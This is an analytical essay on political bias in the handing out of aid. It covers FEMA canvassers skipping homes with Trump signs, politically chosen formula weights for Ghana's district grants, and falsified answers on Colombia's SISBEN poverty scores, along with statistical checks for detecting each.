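Marn'i Washington, an on-call FEMA employee, took over Crew 33 in Highlands County on about 20 October. Two days later, before the crew's first day of canvassing, she told its members to avoid homes with Trump campaign signs. That day two of them wrote in Survey123, the app crews used to log visits, that they had skipped properties because of a "Trump flag". On 26 October she put the instruction in a group chat as one of several "best practices". Five crew members recorded skipping homes for this reason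 between 22 and 27 October.

Crew members began reporting the instruction on 24 October. A FEMA manager phoned Washington on 29 October, and Washington denied giving it, saying her team avoided only homes with signs such as "no trespassing" or "shoot on sight". FEMA fired her on about 9 November, four days after the election.

She has defended her actions on safety grounds. In a November 2024 interview, she said that FEMA teaches "avoidance first, and then de-escalation" (The Washington Times, 2024), and she maintained that her orders came from above. In August 2026 she added that residents had threatened employees and that her team skipped a home only if it had a Trump sign and another indication of hostility (Government Executive, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*, 2026).

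Workers did face danger in some places. Cohen reported for CNN, in *An investigation into FEMA didn't fit Trump's narrative*, that Trump had accused FEMA of neglecting Republican areas after Helene and that the agency pulled some teams out of disaster zones after threats. Under FEMA's field guide, workers were to leave if they felt threatened by "hostile" people, but the guide never defined the word, according to Racket News' *FEMA Workers Improperly Collected Data About Politics of Disaster Victims*. The safety defence fits Crew 33 poorly, however. Washington gave the order before the crew had knocked on any doors. No crew member made a written report of danger at a home with a Trump sign, and her daily summaries mentioned none. Her written instruction also did not require a second sign.

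FEMA's internal investigators concluded that she had acted on her own interpretation. Cameron Hamilton, whom Trump had put in charge of the agency, wrote to Congress in March 2025 that the investigation "found no evidence that this was a systemic problem" (Rep. Buchanan's office, *54 Members of Congress Joined Letter Demanding Answers About Political Discrimination*, 2025). FEMA fired three more employees, mainly for poor supervision or misleading investigators.

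### The Privacy Office's search of written notes

The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, began a second investigation within weeks of the end of the internal one. The first had covered only the 2024 hurricane season, but the department's Privacy Office reviewed all four years of Joe Biden's presidency. It examined whether workers' notes violated the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars agencies, with narrow exceptions, from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech. A worker who writes "Trump sign" in a federal database may therefore break the law even after helping the household.

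The DHS Privacy Office (2025) concluded in its summary of the October 2025 report that FEMA had collected information about political beliefs and used it to make unfair decisions, "such as bypassing select homes". It traced the practice to Hurricane Ida in 2021.

Investigators searched the canvassers' free-text notes for keywords and looked at screenshots of the entries. According to The Washington Times (2025), they counted 102 potential violations: three in 2021, 22 in 2022, nine in 2023 and 68 in 2024. More than 80% involved messages about guns, and about 15% involved pro-Trump messages. The phrase "gun signage" accounted for 72 of the 102, according to Nightingale's *Biden-era FEMA workers felt 'unsafe' at Trump supporters' homes*, an article in the conservative Post Millennial that quotes the full report at length.

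Some of the 102 notes do not describe a skipped home. "Angry political rant", from Kentucky in June 2024, records something a resident said, so the worker had probably met the resident. In other notes, workers reported skipping a home or advised it. In a Pennsylvania note from September 2021, a worker listed several anti-Biden and pro-Trump signs and recommended that nobody visit. In November 2024 a canvasser wrote, "there was a political flyer so I didn't leave a FEMA brochure."

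The gun notes are harder to classify. The Office of Special Counsel lists "Shoot on Sight" signs among the ordinary reasons for FEMA staff to stay away, and current and former FEMA officials told Cohen that workers often noted gun signs to warn colleagues. A Texas note that reads only "pro gun sign" could refer to an opinion about gun law or to a threat. A keyword search returns both kinds, and the reader has to tell them apart. The Privacy Office treated the gun notes as political, so most of the entries in its search for partisan bias were about firearms.

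The number of notes mentioning Trump gives a rough idea of how far the practice spread. Cohen reports that canvassers mentioned Trump 15 times in the four years. In August 2026 the department's inspector general published a separate audit that found 11 skips by Crew 33, all with Trump's name in the notes. If the Privacy Office's search included those 11, all other crews in all other disasters made only four mentions between them, at least two of them in 2021.

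Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, announced that FEMA employees had "systematically refused" to visit such homes, but the Privacy Office did not find that. Like the first investigation, it found no evidence of a directive from FEMA's leaders. It called the lack of rules systemic, since neither policy nor training told canvassers what not to write down or what counted as a hostile home. This is a fair criticism, and the first investigators had less reason to look for the problem. Both inquiries also had interested parties behind them. The first began under the administration it was investigating, and a senior FEMA official told Cohen that Roman Jankowski, the head of the Privacy Office, seemed to have reached his conclusion in advance.

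### The missing denominators

The 68 notes are hard to interpret without the number of visits, which is only partly known for 2024. FEMA crews canvassed 744,288 homes and other sites after Helene and Milton, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs* (2026), which reports the inspector general's audit. Even if all 68 notes came from those two storms, the rate would be about nine per 100,000 sites. FEMA has published no comparable totals for 2021 to 2023.

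The Washington Times reported that political targeting "increased in election years", and the raw counts of flagged notes peak in 2022 and 2024. The table shows how many visits FEMA would have needed in each earlier year to match 2024's rate of flagged notes.

| Year | Flagged notes | Visits that would give the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 | About 33,000 |
| 2022 | 22 | About 241,000 |
| 2023 | 9 | About 99,000 |
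| 2024 | 68 | 744,288 (Helene and Milton only) |

The 2023 rate was the same as the 2024 rate if crews made about 99,000 visits in 2023, and higher if they made fewer. A very large storm season could produce the whole rise. Four years are also too few to establish a cycle. If the order of the years were random, the two election years would rank highest one time in six.

The increase in notes about guns is a further reason for doubt. More than 80% of the 102 notes were about guns, so at most 20 were about anything else, and at least 48 of the 2024 notes concerned guns. In 2021 and 2023 together, workers left only 12 notes of any kind. Gun signs stay up all year, unlike campaign signs, which people put up for elections. An increase in gun notes is therefore at least as likely to reflect more visits, or more fear among workers, as partisanship.

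Comparing known skips with total visits can also make the problem look smaller than it was. Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA under Biden, compared the 11 skipped homes with more than 744,000 visits to argue that the incident was isolated. But 11 is a minimum, because the auditors could count only the skips that workers had explained, and FEMA's procedures did not require an explanation. In November 2024, Criswell had told Congress that the crew skipped more than 20 homes (The Washington Times, 2024). If her earlier figure was right, the notes revealed only about half of the skips, even though this crew was unusually frank about them.

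Criswell testified that a different team had since contacted every home skipped on Washington's orders, according to Carolina Journal's *FEMA administrator testifies before Congress about Helene and Milton response*. The Washington Times reported that someone eventually visited the homes in the older notes, but Cohen found it uncertain whether workers ever went back.

Nobody has shown that a skipped household lost money. Skipped families could still apply online or by phone, as most survivors do. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that FEMA paid over $3 billion to 1.2 million people and households after four recent disasters, including Helene and Milton, an average of roughly $2,500 each. If all of the 20 or so skipped homes in Florida had missed an average payment, the total loss would have been about $50,000. The people most likely to have lost money are those who did not know they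 could apply, and they cannot be identified from records of visits.

### From a skipped door to a biased dataset

Wheeler's *Daily Wire Bombshell Leads To Report Finding FEMA Illegally Skipped Trump Supporters' Homes*, published by the conservative outlet that broke the story, cites the audit's finding that workers logged the 11 homes under generic categories such as "Private Property" and "Not Able to Access Property". Trump's name appeared only in the notes field. Software that reads the categories and ignores the notes would treat these homes as inaccessible.

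Suppose two towns have 1,000 homes each, 300 of them badly damaged. Crews reach 600 homes in the first town and 400 in the second, where many residents display signs that the crews avoid. If damage is spread evenly, the crews record 180 badly damaged homes in the first town and 120 in the second. A program that treats unvisited homes as undamaged will rate need at 18% in the first town and 12% in the second. If the agency then divides 30 caseworkers in proportion, it sends 18 to the first town and 12 to the second, though both need the same help.

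An analyst could instead leave out the unvisited homes. Both towns would then have a rate of 30%, which is correct, but only because the skipped homes were damaged at the same rate as the visited ones. If the crews had skipped the worst-hit lanes and found 80 damaged homes among the 400 they reached, the second town's rate would be 20%. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and the error cannot be corrected from the remaining records alone. A model trained on those records can carry the error into later disasters. If it learns that homes marked "Private Property" rarely apply for aid, it will rank them low after the next storm, crews will visit fewer of them, and the new records will appear to confirm the ranking.

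No one has shown that skipped homes skewed a model at FEMA, and 11 records could not noticeably shift a model trained on hundreds of thousands. The larger risk is the homes that crews did not contact, whatever the reason, because even a slight political lean in so large a group would matter. After Helene and Milton, there were 555,374 such locations. They make up about 75% of the 744,288 total if it includes them, and about 43% of all locations if it does not.

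Canvassing data may also have affected decisions beyond individual visits. The Hill reported that the inspector general set out to examine how FEMA determined "community trends" that affect help for survivors. FEMA has now replaced door-to-door visits with fixed help points, which state and local officials choose through what FEMA calls a "data-informed approach". If those data include the old visit records, a street that crews avoided in 2024 could be further from a help point as a result.

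### Checks that would catch it

The easiest check is to compare the category a crew assigned to a home with the note it wrote. A nightly search for candidates' names in the notes of every home marked inaccessible would have flagged Crew 33 on 22 October, its first day. FEMA did not require senior staff to read the notes, so the agency learned of the order from crew members who objected to it. A crew that knows about the search can hide its reasons by leaving the notes blank.

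FEMA could map non-contact rates against precinct votes without relying on what workers write or recording anyone's politics, because election results are public. If three quarters of visits normally end without contact and 5% of homes in strongly pro-Trump precincts have campaign signs, crews that skip all of those homes would raise the non-contact rate there by only 1.25 points, because most of those visits would have ended without contact anyway. In a single crew's 1,000 visits, chance alone can move the rate by more than two points either way, so the map would not reveal the skipping. Across 20,000 visits in pro-Trump precincts and 20,000 elsewhere, chance would produce a 1.25-point gap less than one time in a hundred, so the map can reveal an agency-wide habit, which was Noem's accusation.

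A higher rate of skipped homes in Republican precincts could have an innocent explanation. Rural homes more often have gates, long drives and no-trespassing signs, and rural precincts mostly vote Republican. To rule this out, analysts would have to compare precincts with similar housing, or different crews in the same precinct.

Re-canvassing a random sample tests the records directly. A second crew, which does not know why the first one failed to make contact, visits homes marked inaccessible and records whether it could reach the door, how bad the damage is and whether the household has applied. These visits also show who missed out on aid. If 300 visits turn up no false entry, FEMA can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are false, but 1% of 555,374 is still more than 5,000 homes. If 3,000 visits turn up none, the limit falls to about 550 homes. A random sample is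 a poor way to find one rogue crew, since even 3,000 visits would have had only about a 6% chance of including one of the 11 homes. Sampling a few homes from every crew would be better.

The Privacy Office recommended replacing free text with standard dropdown options. This would stop workers from recording residents' politics, but it would also have hidden the Florida case, in which the standard categories were misleading and the real reasons were in the notes. The inspector general recommended standard reasons for every skipped home and regular checks by supervisors, which would preserve more of the evidence. A dropdown would be safer if FEMA paired it with repeat visits, because a worker can choose a false category as easily as leave out a note.

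FEMA has lost access to the old records it would need to run any of these checks on past disasters. The inspector general asked for the data in March 2025. That September, the contractor shut down the system because Noem, who had to approve any spending above $100,000, had not acted on FEMA's request to fund the contract. The auditors therefore could not determine whether crews had skipped homes for political reasons in other disasters. FEMA told them it would have to sign a new contract with the same vendor to restore the data.

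## Ghana's district grants: political choice of the formula

Unlike the Florida crew leader, who broke her agency's rules, governments in Ghana have been able to steer grants for roads and schools within the rules, because they can propose a new formula every year and then apply it correctly to every district.

### Who writes the formula

The grants come from the District Assemblies Common Fund. The constitution requires Parliament to give the districts at least 5% of national revenue each year and to approve the formula for sharing it, according to the clause a member read out in a February debate (Parliament of Ghana, 2026). *Strengthening state effectiveness through fiscal decentralisation* (Hanson, 2026) explains that districts spend the money on roads, schools and sanitation. *Rewarding Allegiance* (Brunnschweiler and Obeng, 2023) puts central transfers at over 80% of district revenue.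 For 2026 Parliament approved 8.77 billion Ghanaian cedis (GH¢) for 261 districts, according to *Parliament approves 2026 formula for DACF, allocating GH¢8.76 billion for disbursement* (Arthur-Mensah, 2026).

The fund's administrator drafts the formula and Parliament votes on it. The president appoints the administrator and, as IFPRI points out, can reward or punish MPs for their votes. Parliament passed the 2023 formula unanimously, Peace FM Online reported, and the minority leader seconded the 2026 one. The opposition's support is weak evidence that the formula is neutral, because the 2026 package also gave MPs GH¢263 million to monitor projects in their constituencies. MyJoyOnline reports that MPs share this money equally, so each gets nearly GH¢1 million.

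The formula is a weighted sum of up to four criteria. The equality criterion gives every district the same amount. Need favours districts with fewer services, responsiveness rewards districts for raising their own revenue, and service pressure compensates districts for crowded facilities. *Intergovernmental Fiscal Transfers and Tactical Political Maneuverings* (Fumey, 2017) describes a version in force by 2014, and the press reports give the weights for 2023 and 2026.

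| Criterion | By 2014 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| Need | 45% | 38% | 53% |
| Responsiveness | 6% | None | None |
| Service pressure | 4% | 2% | 7% |

In Fumey's version, the measure of need combined six indicators: health facilities, health workers, schools, trained teachers, tarred roads and drinking water. The 2026 formula ranks districts by how well supplied they are and gives the most to the worst supplied.

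Even the equality weight has a political side, because it gives small districts more per person. If about GH¢8 billion of the 2026 money goes through the formula, a 40% weight gives each district about GH¢12 million. That is about GH¢240 a head in a district of 50,000 people and GH¢24 in a city of 500,000. An MP from Takoradi said in the 2026 debate that the weight had just risen from 20%. If so, it went from 60% to 20% to 40% in three years. Each 20-point move shifts about GH¢1.6 billion between equal shares and the other criteria. The same MP warned that Kumasi, Tema and Sekondi-Takoradi could start demanding a separate municipality for each constituency. They would have a financial reason to, because a city that splits in two receives two equal shares.

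### Closely contested districts got more

Banful (2011), in *Do formula-based intergovernmental transfer mechanisms eliminate politically motivated targeting?*, studied the fund from 1994 to 2005. She related each district's grant per resident to the margin between the two main parties there in the previous presidential election. Her regressions used fixed effects, which compare a district with itself in other years and so remove the effect of anything constant, such as its distance from the capital. Grants per resident were higher where the margin was narrower, as the swing theory predicts.

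Banful traced this to the formula, which the government changed in every year she studied except 1995. The changes tended to help districts with narrow vote margins. She concluded that the government had chosen and amended the indicators and weights to produce the pattern it wanted.

The formula may still have done some good. In earlier work cited by IFPRI, Miguel and Zaidi found that in 1998 the government spent 27% more per pupil in districts that had voted overwhelmingly for the ruling party. Money distributed under the formula did not reward loyalty in that way. *Do institutions limit clientelism?* (Banful 2009) argues that the fund had not completely failed to limit political influence, and that much depends on how and when a government can alter the formula.

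Grants can also be steered when they are paid. In early results, summarised in the Center for Global Development's *Institutions to Limit Patronage Politics in Africa* (2007), Banful compared what the formula allocated to each district with what the district received. Political influence was more visible in the payments than in the allocations, and the proportion paid out followed the electoral cycle. An audit of the formula alone would have missed this. The gap can be large. The fund's administrator told Parliament in 2026 that districts were still owed GH¢7.33 billion from 2024.

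### Four districts and two indicators

Suppose four districts of 100,000 people each share GH¢100 million. Hill votes heavily for the incumbent, Coast and Plain vote heavily for the opposition, and Lake is closely divided. The formula has two need indicators, missing classrooms and residents without safe water. Each district receives, in millions of cedis,

100 × (c × its share of missing classrooms + w × its share of residents without safe water)

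where the weights c and w add up to 1. The government has been using 0.6 for classrooms and 0.4 for water. After a cholera outbreak, the administrator proposes to swap them.

| District | Share of missing classrooms | Share of residents without safe water | Old grant | New grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 35% | 15% | 27 | 23 |
| Lake | 15% | 40% | 25 | 30 |
| Coast | 20% | 25% | 22 | 23 |
| Plain | 30% | 20% | 26 | 24 |

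The swing district gains GH¢5 million, mostly at the expense of the incumbent's own stronghold. The data are accurate, dirty water is a serious reason to change the weights, and two districts with the same shortages would receive the same grant under either formula. Applying a formula equally to every district guarantees only that equal shortages bring equal grants. Whoever chooses the weights still decides which shortages count most, and can calculate the resulting grants before deciding.

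Each grant is linear in the weights. Lake has 40% of the water shortage and 15% of the classroom shortage, so each 10 points of weight moved from classrooms to water adds GH¢2.5 million to its grant. If each district's share of the water shortage equalled its share of the classroom shortage, changing the weights would not change any grant. A government has more room to redirect money when districts' shortages differ more and when the formula has more indicators. Ghana's governments have had considerable room, with six need indicators and several broader criteria.

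### Replaying the formula

The new weights are defensible, so judging them on their own won't reveal political targeting. A better test is to rerun the allocation under many defensible weightings and count how many give the swing district at least as much money as the adopted weighting did. If very few do, the adopted formula is an outlier in the incumbent's favour.

Lake's grant is GH¢(15 + 25w) million, where w is the weight on water. If any weight from 30% to 70% is reasonable, there are 41 possible formulas in whole percentages, and 11 of them (27%) give Lake at least the GH¢30 million it received. That share is unremarkable. If the government had chosen a weight of 70%, only that one formula of the 41 would have given Lake as much, and an investigator would have reason to ask for the files.

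Experts have used the same reasoning on electoral maps, where it is called outlier analysis. North Carolina's 2016 congressional map gave Republicans ten of 13 seats. For a lawsuit challenging the map, the mathematician Jonathan Mattingly used a computer to draw more than 24,000 maps that followed non-partisan criteria such as equal populations and compact districts. Over 99% of them gave Republicans fewer than ten seats. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in 2019 that federal courts could not decide claims of partisan map-drawing, partly because it saw no agreed standard of fairness.

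That objection is more serious for grants. Map-drawers work under legal criteria that exist before the dispute, but no law lists the acceptable weights for water and classrooms, so somebody has to decide which weights are defensible. In the example, an analyst who considers a water weight above 60% unreasonable will count 31 formulas instead of 41, and the adopted one will be the best of them for Lake. Lowering the limit by ten points turns an ordinary grant into a one-in-31 outlier. A government's own expert could allow every weight from 0% to 100%, and 41 of the 101 formulas would then do at least as well for Lake as the adopted one.

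An analyst can reduce this problem by fixing the range of weights before looking at any votes, and by taking it from people with no stake in the result. The weights could come from earlier years, other countries' formulas, or a panel of engineers and teachers. The analyst can then report how the result changes as the range widens. If the adopted formula is extreme under every proposed range, the choice among them doesn't affect the conclusion.

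Banful made an early calculation of this kind in the 2007 results, working out what districts would have received under other formulas. She concluded that politics had influenced the formula, at least in election years. The timing of the changes would not be enough to establish this, because Fumey's timeline shows that the government changed the formula in every election year from 1996 to 2012 but also in nearly all the other years.

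The direction of the ten changes between 1996 and 2005 is more informative. If each neutral change had an even chance of helping closely contested districts, eight or more of the ten would help them only about one time in 18. The test is demanding in Ghana because the contested districts change. Brunnschweiler and Obeng note that a district's voting pattern seldom lasts more than two elections. A minister with a sincere and settled preference for water would have no reason to keep changing the formula to favor whichever districts were currently close, but a minister looking for votes would.

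### Later evidence from Ghana

Banful's fixed-effects method does not allow for past grants affecting later ones. If a grant builds a clinic this year, for example, the district scores lower on health need next year, which affects its next grant. Fumey used a dynamic model, which includes the previous year's grant, to study 167 districts from 1994 to 2014. According to Fumey's working paper, grants rose by 8.4% in election years, and swing districts received 5.2% more than other districts. Up to 2004, the advantage went mainly to aligned districts, which received about 2% more. After that, it shifted to swing districts, which received about 5% more.

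These effect sizes are plausible but less certain than they look. The 2017 slides define the swing variable as the share of a district's constituencies that were closely fought, and its coefficient is negative, which taken literally means that swing districts got less. The conclusion that they got more holds only if the variable measures the winning margin, as the theory part of the slides suggests. *Political Economy of Intergovernmental Fiscal Transfers* covers the same number of districts over the same years but separates urban from rural districts. Grants were 6.4% higher in urban swing districts and 3.5% higher in rural aligned ones, rising to 10% and 5% in election years. Pooling urban and rural districts would make both strategies harder to detect.

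Brunnschweiler and Obeng extended the data to 2018 and applied the close-election method to seats in Parliament. Districts that the ruling party had barely won received less than districts it had barely lost. They interpreted this as swing targeting, but because both groups of districts were closely divided, it looks more like a particular kind of swing targeting, an attempt to win back seats the party had just lost.

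Brazil's presidents gave smaller grants to towns their allies had narrowly lost. Ghana's presidents are better placed to claim credit for spending in opposition districts, because they appoint every district's chief executive, who represents them when a new school opens.

Brunnschweiler and Obeng found that grants peaked in the middle of the electoral term and were about GH¢7.4 million lower per district in election years, which contradicts Fumey's finding of an election-year increase. Both results could be right, because Brunnschweiler and Obeng looked at central grants more broadly and used a different method, but the election-year increase is not settled. They also found that the alignment effect disappeared in districts that the government had broken up. The number of districts grew from 110 in 1994 to 216 by the end of their sample, and each new boundary makes it harder to know which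 voters a grant will reach. Critics suspect that politics shaped the later boundaries, though Banful found only minimal political influence in the first round of splits, in 2004.

### False populations and changed formulas elsewhere

Rerunning a formula with different weights will not detect manipulation of the data it uses. Brazil shares federal revenue with its towns by a formula that uses population estimates, and Litschig (2012), in *Are rules-based government programs shielded from special-interest politics?*, found political manipulation in those estimates. Towns where the right and its opponents were roughly tied gained relative to both opposition towns and conservative strongholds. The central government was right-wing, so this again fits swing targeting. Litschig points out that earlier research had concentrated on money that politicians hand out at their discretion, and so may have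 understated how much money they steer.

Every replay of the Brazilian formula with new weights would have used the same false populations. An analyst can instead replay it with populations from an independent source, such as a later census, and compare the errors with the votes. Honest estimates will also contain errors, but they should not overstate population more in marginal towns than in safe ones, unless marginal towns are harder to count for some other reason, such as fast growth. Ghana's formula could be manipulated in the same way, because its figures come from the statistical service, two ministries' agencies for schools and health, the water agencies and the road departments, all of which answer to the central government.

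The US Congress changed the formula in public, through four Covid-19 relief laws that provided about $900 billion for state and local governments. *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds* (Clemens and Veuger, 2021) compares the laws of 2020, when the parties shared power, with the American Rescue Plan of March 2021, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. Under the American Rescue Plan, a state with an all-Democratic delegation in Congress gained about $300 per resident relative to a state with an all-Republican one.

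Part of the gain came from a change in the need measure. Congress distributed general relief largely by population in 2020 and by unemployment in 2021, and unemployment was higher in states that lean Democratic. This is a real example of moving weight from classrooms to water. Unemployment is a sensible measure of need in a pandemic, and legislators could prefer it without a partisan motive. But the formula counted everyone out of work in late 2020, including people in states where unemployment had been high for years. Rerunning the formula with the increase in unemployment since 2019 would show how much of the Democratic advantage reflected damage from the pandemic.

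Other evidence does not fit a simple account of partisan formulas. Education money showed no partisan shift, because its formulas mostly follow pupil numbers, while transport money shifted strongly towards Democratic states. Much of the $300 came from the size of the package. Clemens and Veuger estimated the remaining need at no more than $200 billion, but Congress provided $500 billion, so a modest tilt in the shares produced a large gap in dollars.

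The advantage of small states was larger than the partisan advantage and had little to do with party. Across the four laws, each additional member of Congress per million residents was associated with about $670 more per resident. Montana has three members for about a million people and Arkansas has six for about three million, so Montana has one more per million. Most of the small-state advantage came through minimum amounts for every state, which work like Ghana's equality share. The advantage hardly changed when Clemens and Veuger controlled for lost revenue and unemployment. A replay that tested only for partisan bias would pass these formulas, though the small-state advantage moves them further from need than the partisan part does.

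### Who should choose the weights

India gives part of this job to a Finance Commission, a constitutional body that India's president appoints about every five years to recommend how the states should share central taxes. IFPRI, citing Khemani's 2007 study of India's transfers, credits the commission with "apparent success" in removing political bias as an important consideration. The rural-urban study recommends a similar independent body for Ghana, which would send its formula directly to Parliament. Ghana's president could then no longer decide which formula MPs see, provided that the president does not choose the body's members. The existing administrator is already a separate office, but it is useful to a president because the president appoints the administrator.

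Fumey recommends a law that allows revisions to the formula only every five years. Ghana votes every four years, so one revision in four would still fall in an election year. But each formula would cover at least one election whose marginal districts its drafters could not yet know. A biased or otherwise bad formula would also last five years. The automatic triggers proposed for American disaster aid have the same drawback.

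Publishing the alternative weightings would cost less than a new commission. Before MPs vote, the administrator could give Parliament each weighting the staff considered and the grant every district would receive under it. Brunnschweiler and Obeng report that, in the years up to 2018, districts learned the details of the formula only two years later, after the money had gone out. Neither a commission nor early publication would cover money outside the formula. In 2026 that includes GH¢98 million for "strategic or intervention projects" and GH¢88 million for districts in distress, which someone has to select.

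## Colombia's poverty score: altered answers and a threshold

Ghana's governments could steer grants by choosing the formula's weights. In Colombia in the late 1990s, the national government fixed the weights, but false answers changed the poverty scores of about three million people, by one estimate.

### How a family got its score

SISBEN, a Spanish abbreviation for a system of selecting beneficiaries, dates from the early 1990s. It is a proxy-means test, which estimates a family's poverty from its housing, schooling and other characteristics. Municipal interviewers took a questionnaire door to door in poorer neighbourhoods. The National Planning Department (DNP) wrote the questions and the computer program that turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. But each municipality decided when to interview and processed the answers itself. An urban family that scored 47 or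 below could get subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, a wider range of benefits such as food for the elderly and help with housing.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) reproduces the scoring table, which can be used to score an invented family of two parents and two small children living in two rooms. The parents finished primary school and work in small firms without social security. The family's income is 0.3 of the minimum wage per person.

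| Part of the score | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Primary school, small firm, no social security | 7.60 |
| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof, cement floor, a few appliances | 17.35 |
| Demographics | Four people in two rooms, two earners, low income | 5.65 |
| Utilities | Piped water, sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
| Total | | 47.96 |

This family narrowly fails to qualify. If a clerk enters its income one band lower, the score falls by 1.3 points to 46.6, and the family gets health insurance.

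### Interviews before elections, then lower scores

Camacho and Conover studied records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people in towns and cities, roughly 40% of Colombia's population. They found two successive patterns.

Up to 1997, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 vote. Many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, so a mayor could please voters by sending interviewers. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they still had reason to please voters because their parties could keep the office and many mayors later ran for other posts. Camacho and Conover call this timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

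Sometime after July 1997, the DNP explained the algorithm to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared exactly at the threshold of 47, with many more people scoring just below it than just above it. The study's histograms show the percentage of people at each score. On that scale, the drop at 47 was between 0.02 and 0.08 in every year from 1994 to 1997, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998 and 1.21 in 1999, and peaked at 1.68 in 2001. The election-time jumps in interviews disappeared over the same period.

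Camacho and Conover explain the switch with a model in which a mayor can win votes in two ways, by holding a share n of the interviews before the election or by lowering the scores of a share p of the people above the threshold. The mayor's best mix satisfies

p / n = (η / c) × (1 − F) / F

where F is the share of people who qualify honestly, c measures how costly cheating is, and η measures how costly it is to crowd interviews into the campaign. If half the population qualifies, the last fraction equals 1 and only the costs matter. Publishing the formula made cheating easier, which lowered c. Halving c doubles the amount of cheating relative to early interviews.

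### The density test

A density test looks for this cliff. Unaltered scores should be spread smoothly, because families at 46.9 and 47.1 hardly differ. The analyst counts the cases in narrow bands of scores, fits one line to the bands below the threshold and another to those above it, and compares the heights of the lines at the threshold. The lines are needed because a town can have more people at 46 than at 48 for ordinary reasons, but the count should not jump in between.

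Suppose a town has 1,860 families with scores between 44 and 50, and officials lower the scores of 228 of them.

| Score | Families, honest scores | Families, after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 45 | 298 | 330 |
| 45 to 46 | 306 | 370 |
| 46 to 47 | 308 | 440 |
| 47 to 48 | 311 | 200 |
| 48 to 49 | 319 | 240 |
| 49 to 50 | 318 | 280 |

With honest scores, the two lines reach the threshold at about 312 and 311 families, compared with about 463 and 180 after the changes. With counts of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 60.

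A scoring formula could also create a cliff by itself, if far more combinations of answers added up to 46 than to 48. Camacho and Conover ruled this out by counting how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations lead to each score. The count peaks at a score of around 50 and has no cliff at 47.

The density test works only if cheaters aim just below the threshold. If officials gave every favoured family a score of 31, the number of families would not drop sharply at 47. Something very similar happened in at least one municipality.

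### Repeated answers

On a single day, this municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all of whom scored 31. The records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions for everyone, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. At the average household size in the records, 45,000 people would live in about 13,000 homes. If each household interview took 20 minutes, the town would have needed about 550 interviewers working eight hours without a break.

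Camacho and Conover found such cases by searching each municipality, month by month, for families whose four component scores all matched those of another family. They ranked each municipality-month by its share of such families and flagged the top fifth, which contained about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national household survey. Interviews after 1997 accounted for 91% of them, compared with about 60% if interviews had been spread evenly over the ten years.

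The 415,000 is not a count of frauds, since the top-fifth cutoff is arbitrary and some neighbours in identical flats really do give identical answers. But innocent matches should also appear at scores above 47, and almost none did.

### Recomputed scores

An official can falsify a score by overwriting it or by changing the answers behind it. To tell the two apart, Camacho and Conover ran the recorded answers through the algorithm again. The housing and utilities scores matched the recorded ones for more than 99% of households, the education scores for 97.5% and the demographic scores for 88.6%. The recomputed totals showed the same sharp drop at 47. So in most places someone had changed the answers, and the government's program had then correctly calculated a score from them.

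Most of the demographic mismatches came from that year's minimum wage, which the program probably asked the clerk to type in. The wage implied by the scores differed from the official one in 720 municipalities. This could be a typing error or a very efficient way to cheat. If a clerk enters a minimum wage that is 25% too high, the invented family's income falls from 0.3 to 0.24 of the minimum wage, which moves it into the lower band and under the threshold. The same entry would lower the score of every family in town near the edge of an income band.

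The manipulation was cruder in a few places. The algorithm can produce a whole-number score in only two ways, yet four municipalities in one department (a Colombian province) recorded many whole-number scores, all below the threshold. Eight other municipalities gave 14,354 families a score of zero, mostly after 1998.

### Surveys that nobody had reason to falsify

Real hardship could also have pushed families below 47. Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999, soon after the cliff appeared. To check this, Camacho and Conover applied the SISBEN algorithm to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which no benefit depended on the answers. The 1993 survey is the closest match to SISBEN, because the government used it as a pilot and the wording is almost identical.

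None of the surveys shows a sharp drop at a score of 47. The SISBEN scores for 1994 look much like those in the 1993 survey, but by 2003, scores had risen in the surveys and fallen in the SISBEN records. The surveys are small, with 9,000 to 20,000 urban households each, and the questions in the later ones differ somewhat. Neither weakness would hide a drop as large as the one in the SISBEN records.

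Camacho and Conover found no sign that municipalities had interviewed richer neighbourhoods first and got better at finding poor people. The number of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, and the municipalities that interviewed later were not significantly poorer than the early ones. In any case, a recession or better targeting would move the whole distribution to the left, not cause a sharp drop in the number of people between scores of 47 and 48.

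### Close mayoral races

The evidence for a political motive comes from elections, since families and interviewers had their own reasons to cheat and none of the evidence above is specifically political. For each municipality, Camacho and Conover measured the cliff in the six months before a mayoral election and compared it with how close the previous race had been. They used fixed effects, as Banful did in Ghana.

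The cliff was larger where races were closer. A winning margin about 18 points narrower was associated with a cliff about 0.18 standard deviations larger, roughly 15% of the average cliff. This is a modest effect, estimated from only 132 observations. As a placebo test, Camacho and Conover repeated the exercise for the six months before the campaign and found no such relationship. For the same months one year earlier, the estimate was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero but also not clearly different from 0.18, so the placebo is only limited reassurance.

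The cliff was also slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers, but these municipalities may differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Who changed the answers?

The study cannot show who falsified a given record. Families hid possessions, and some people reportedly borrowed children to look poorer. Interviewers could have sold favourable answers, and clerks could have changed them later, with or without an order from the mayor. The 45,000 identical records point to someone in the municipal office, because no group of neighbours could have arranged them. But Camacho and Conover roughly estimate, from the gap between the SISBEN records and the surveys, that three million people's scores were changed. The flagged group of 415,000 equals only about 14% of that number.

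The records also do not include anyone's vote, which is a large gap in a case of political targeting. The study supports the claim that mayors used the score to win elections, but it doesn't show whether they rewarded loyal supporters, courted undecided voters or helped anyone who asked.
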